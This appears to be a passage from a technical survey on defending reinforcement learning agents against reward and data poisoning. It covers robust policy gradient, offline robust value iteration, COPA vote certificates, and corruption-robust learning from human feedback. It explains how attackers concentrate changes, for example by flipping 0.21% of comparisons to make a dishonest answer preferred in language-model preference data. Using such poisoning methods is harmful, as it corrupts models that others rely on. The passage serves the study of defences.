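An attacker who controls 1% of user accounts may corrupt 1% of the episodes for as long as the agent keeps learning. The number of corrupted episodes then grows in proportion to $T$ and soon exceeds what SUPERVISED.C can handle.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, study this case. Their attacker may corrupt a share $\varepsilon$ of all episodes and sees each action before deciding whether to replace the reward and the next state. They prove that some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. For every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy whose score is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best. (They state the result for the discounted return, where the figure is $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$.)

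An example with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1 shows where this figure comes from. The first action has an average reward of 0.5. The second has an average of either $0.5+\varepsilon/2$ or $0.5-\varepsilon/2$. If the higher value is true, the attacker can make it look like the lower one by turning ones into zeros in a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes. The agent sees the same data in both cases and makes the same choice, so in one of them it loses $\varepsilon/2$.

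The positive results concern natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. At each step it samples state-action pairs, estimates each pair's Q-value from one episode, fits a linear function of the features to these estimates, and makes the actions with high fitted values more likely. If the false rewards are bounded, the unmodified method finds a policy with a gap of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A small share of bounded errors adds an amount of order $\varepsilon$ to the average squared error of the fit, so a typical error in the Q-values is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

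Ordinary regression has no such protection against unbounded rewards, since one false reward of a billion can ruin the fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter outliers from the data before fitting. Their filtered method works for corruption of any size and has a gap of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With 1% of the episodes corrupt, the unavoidable loss in score is 0.005, while $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is 0.32, ignoring constant factors.

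Both guarantees bound the true return, and the agent doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. But it must start from a distribution of states and actions that covers what a good policy would do, so in practice someone has to supply a reasonable exploration policy. Zhang and colleagues also built a neural-network version and report strong results on simulated robots, but the proofs cover only Q-values that are linear in known features.

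### Learning from a fixed log

An agent that learns offline, from a log it can't add to, is in a worse position. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker inspect a log of $N$ records and replace a share $\varepsilon$ of them. With $d$ features, every algorithm has a gap of at least order $dH\varepsilon$ in some environment, even if the attacker changes only rewards. A table has one feature per state-action pair, so $d=|S||A|$.

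The extra factor $d$ arises because the attacker can concentrate on one pair. Some pair accounts for at most a share $1/d$ of the log. By making all its changes there, the attacker can corrupt a share $d\varepsilon$ of that pair's records and shift its average reward by the same amount. Suppose another pair's reward lies halfway between the observed average and the lowest possible true average. The agent can't tell which pair is better, and if it chooses wrongly it loses $d\varepsilon/2$ at every step. Corrupting 1% of the records can reduce the agent's reward by up to 0.09 per step in Navigation, which has 18 pairs, and by up to 0.36 in grid world, which has 72. Once $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, no method can give a useful guarantee for every environment.

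Zhang and colleagues come fairly close to this limit with a robust version of value iteration:

1. Split the log at random into $H$ parts, one for each step of an episode.
2. Starting with the last step and working backwards, take each record's reward plus the estimated value of its next state, and fit these sums to the features with a regression method that tolerates outliers.
3. If the log covers some pairs poorly, subtract a penalty from the estimates for those pairs.
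4. Choose the action with the highest resulting estimate in each state, and use that estimate as the state's value for the next round.

If the log covers everything well, the agent needs no penalty and doesn't have to know $\varepsilon$. As the log grows, the gap falls to order $H^3\varepsilon/\xi$, where $\xi$ measures how well the log covers the least-covered direction in feature space. In the tabular case, $\xi$ is the smallest share of records on any state-action pair, so it is at most $1/d$. With even coverage, the guaranteed gap is larger than the unavoidable loss by a factor of order $H^2$. For example, with 18 evenly covered pairs, ten-step episodes and 0.01% corrupt records, the guaranteed gap is about 1.9 out of a possible return of 10 (with constants set to 1), while the unavoidable loss is 0.009.

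Real logs rarely cover every state-action pair, but the agent can still compete with any policy that the log covers, such as that of the doctors or drivers who produced the data. Let $c$ be the largest ratio, over all pairs, of that policy's share of time on a pair to the log's share of records on it. In the tabular case, the penalty for a pair with a share $\nu$ of the records is about $H\sqrt{\varepsilon/\nu}$, and the remaining gap is of order $H^2d\sqrt{c\,\varepsilon}$. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for full coverage. In the same small example with $c=2$, corrupting one record in a million allows a gap of about 3 out of 10.

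The penalty also requires the agent to know $\varepsilon$, or a good upper bound on it, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose 1% of the records concern one action and all show a reward of 1, while the other 99% concern a second action and average 0.5. If the log is clean, the first action is better. But an attacker who can alter 1% of the records could have changed every reward for the first action from 0 to 1. An agent that does well on all clean logs has to choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 if the log is corrupt.

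As with the assumed margin, the defender can't tell from the rewards whether anyone has altered them. An agent that is still interacting with the environment can address this by trying the first action a few hundred more times. The attacker would then have to corrupt a much larger share of the data to keep up the deception.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) later extended these guarantees beyond linear models, and *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) extended them to problems where only a few of many features matter.

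### Training on separate parts of the data and voting

The guarantees so far hold for idealised environments and contain unspecified constants. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, instead compute a specific number for a specific trained agent, and they can use any offline learning algorithm, including deep ones:

1. Sort the logged trajectories into $u$ groups with a fixed rule that looks only at the trajectory itself, such as the sum of all its pixel values.
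2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, let the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one group and so changes at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the new one may land in a different group. Suppose 50 policies cast 25, 20 and 5 votes for three actions. Two changes can narrow the lead to 23 to 22 at most, so the winner stays the same. Three changes can reverse it to 22 to 23, so the certificate for this state is two changes.

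Wu and colleagues define the certificate for a clean log, but a defender who has only a log that may be poisoned can also use it. If that log differs from the clean one by at most two changes, agents trained on the two logs would take the same action in this state.

This certificate guarantees only that the poisoning doesn't change the action, which may be bad even when the log is clean. With 50 policies, it also can't cover more than about 25 changes, however many trajectories the log contains, because that many changes can overturn even a unanimous vote. Splitting the log into more groups raises this limit but leaves less data for each policy.

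A second certificate does bound the true return. It starts from the agent's trajectory without poisoning. The defender then raises the assumed number of changes step by step, works out which other actions could win the vote in each state, and follows every resulting branch. The lowest total reward on any branch is the guaranteed minimum for that number of changes. The method assumes a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, and the defender must be able to run it and observe its true rewards. A defender with a poisoned log and such a simulator could simply run the agent and measure its return, so the certificate is mainly useful for checking, from a clean log, how much later tampering the training process could withstand.

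An attacker may need to change only a few critical decisions, such as the one just before the ball reaches the paddle in Pong, and votes in such states are often close. Wu and colleagues therefore tested two variants that add up votes over several recent states. One always uses the same number of states, and the other picks the number that gives the winning action the largest average lead. The table shows the variants' average scores without poisoning, using 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm. Freeway and Breakout are Atari games, and Highway is a driving simulation.

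| Voting rule | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 10.95 | 60.25 | 29.05 |
| Last four states | 11.65 | 14.95 | 13.43 |
| Flexible window, up to five states | 11.90 | 45.00 | 22.51 |

The measured certificates follow a similar pattern, with Freeway agents keeping their actions under the most changes, followed by those in Highway and then Breakout. Pooling votes over time strengthened both kinds of certificate in Freeway, where a good action usually stays good for several steps. In Highway and Breakout, the best action changes quickly, and voting on the current state alone was usually better. QR-DQN and C51, which learn the whole distribution of returns, generally had stronger certificates than DQN.

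Wu and colleagues computed the return certificate over only the first 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, because the number of branches grows quickly and full Atari episodes can last tens of thousands of steps. Highway episodes have only 30 steps, so the certificate covers the whole episode.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Agents that learn online with deep networks have less protection. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the learning algorithm and only limited changes to the rewards. The attack works because any efficient learner spends most of its training on actions that look optimal or nearly so. A defender can't remove this weakness without making the agent learn less efficiently.

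Recent defences improve measured performance but don't guarantee a return. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns first from logged data and then from live interaction, and both may be corrupted. They found that corrupted data gives the policy heavy tails, meaning it puts too much probability on extreme actions, so the agent explores badly once it goes live. Their method, RPEX, counteracts this by reweighting actions according to their probability. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, it outperformed earlier methods across a wide range of corruption types.

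The transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues trained against simulated attackers learns each new task from the history in its input, so false rewards can mislead it at any time after deployment. Poisoning rewards after training has no effect on an ordinary agent, which no longer uses them. Sasnauskas and colleagues report that the transformer's robustness in bandit problems carries over to attackers who adapt and to environments with changing states. However, a kind of attacker they didn't test could do more damage.

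The threat model in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) is the closest to that of Banihashem and colleagues, since the attacker also alters rewards subtly to make a chosen policy appear optimal. The agent trains in several randomly picked environments, and the defence averages the rewards across them. Averaging shrinks each false change to a tenth of its size if one environment in ten is poisoned, but leaves the changes intact if the attacker has altered all ten in the same way. The defence therefore relies on some reward sources being unpoisoned, whereas the max-min defence infers the true rewards from a single poisoned source. Bouhaddi and Adi left an experimental comparison with other defences to future work.

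### Running the max-min defence on estimates

A defender could try to adapt the max-min defence to this setting by estimating the transition probabilities and poisoned rewards from samples and using the estimates in the linear program. None of the methods above does this, and two parts of the defence fail under this approach.

The first is the search for tied pairs. Estimated rewards contain random errors, which hide exact ties just as noise added after the attack does. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the defender needs about 100 million samples of a pair to estimate its reward to within 0.0001, the tolerance that Banihashem and colleagues use. With a wider tolerance, the defender needs far fewer samples but may treat extra pairs as tied.

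Errors in the transition probabilities can do more harm. The defence policy usually satisfies its alignment constraints with equality, so a slight error can make the real alignment negative and leave the policy with no guaranteed minimum. If the defender knows how large the error might be, it can prevent this by adding a buffer to the constraints. In the two-state environment, requiring an alignment of at least 0.02 instead of 0 protects against any estimation error that shifts the alignment by up to 0.02. The agent then switches out of state 2 slightly less often, and the certificate falls from 1.58 to 1.57. In other environments the buffer may lower the certificate much more, or there may be no policy that satisfies it.

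The fallback policy, which never takes the target's actions, is easier to transfer because it does not use tied pairs or alignments. Once the defender has identified the target policy, the agent can learn from samples with those actions removed.

Offline learning, like the max-min approach, plans for the worst case. An agent that subtracts a penalty for poorly covered state-action pairs in effect assumes the lowest values consistent with the log. But it derives these values from the permitted share of corrupt records and treats every direction of change as equally possible. The max-min defender knows which rewards the attacker would have raised and which it would have lowered, so it can guarantee a minimum return against changes of any size.

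### Poisoned human preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons, where a person sees two answers and picks the better one. They assume that these choices reflect some underlying reward and try to recover it through training. An attacker can poison a comparison by falsifying the choice or by writing or selecting the pair of answers.

An attacker can reverse the majority preference on a rare topic by changing only a few comparisons. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 comparisons concern one question, and 70 of the 100 people asked prefer the honest answer. If the attacker flips 21 of those 70 choices, or 0.21% of the data, the other answer has a majority of 51 to 49. A method that uses only the choices can't distinguish this from a real majority. The unavoidable loss in offline learning grows with the number of features because an attacker can concentrate changes in the same way.

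Some methods have guarantees under the true preferences. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) estimates the set of reward functions that could underlie the corrupted comparisons, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over this set. The second step has the same structure as the max-min defence, but the set comes from a limit on the share of corrupt comparisons, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, rather than from a model of what the attacker wants.

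*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this line of work to several agents, each with its own preferences over the same pairs of trajectories. There may be no single best policy, so the method looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons is corrupt, the method guarantees that no agent could gain more than an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ by deviating. The bound also depends on the number of features and on how well the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour.

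Those factors make the guarantee hard to apply to a language model. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in a known list of features and that the clean data covers the behaviour in question. The reward behind human judgements of text probably depends on far more than 100 features, and with 1% corruption, the offline lower bound already rules out a useful guarantee at 100. The guarantee also compares each agent's policy only with the alternatives open to that agent, so it doesn't ensure that the equilibrium is good for the people whose preferences the agents represent.
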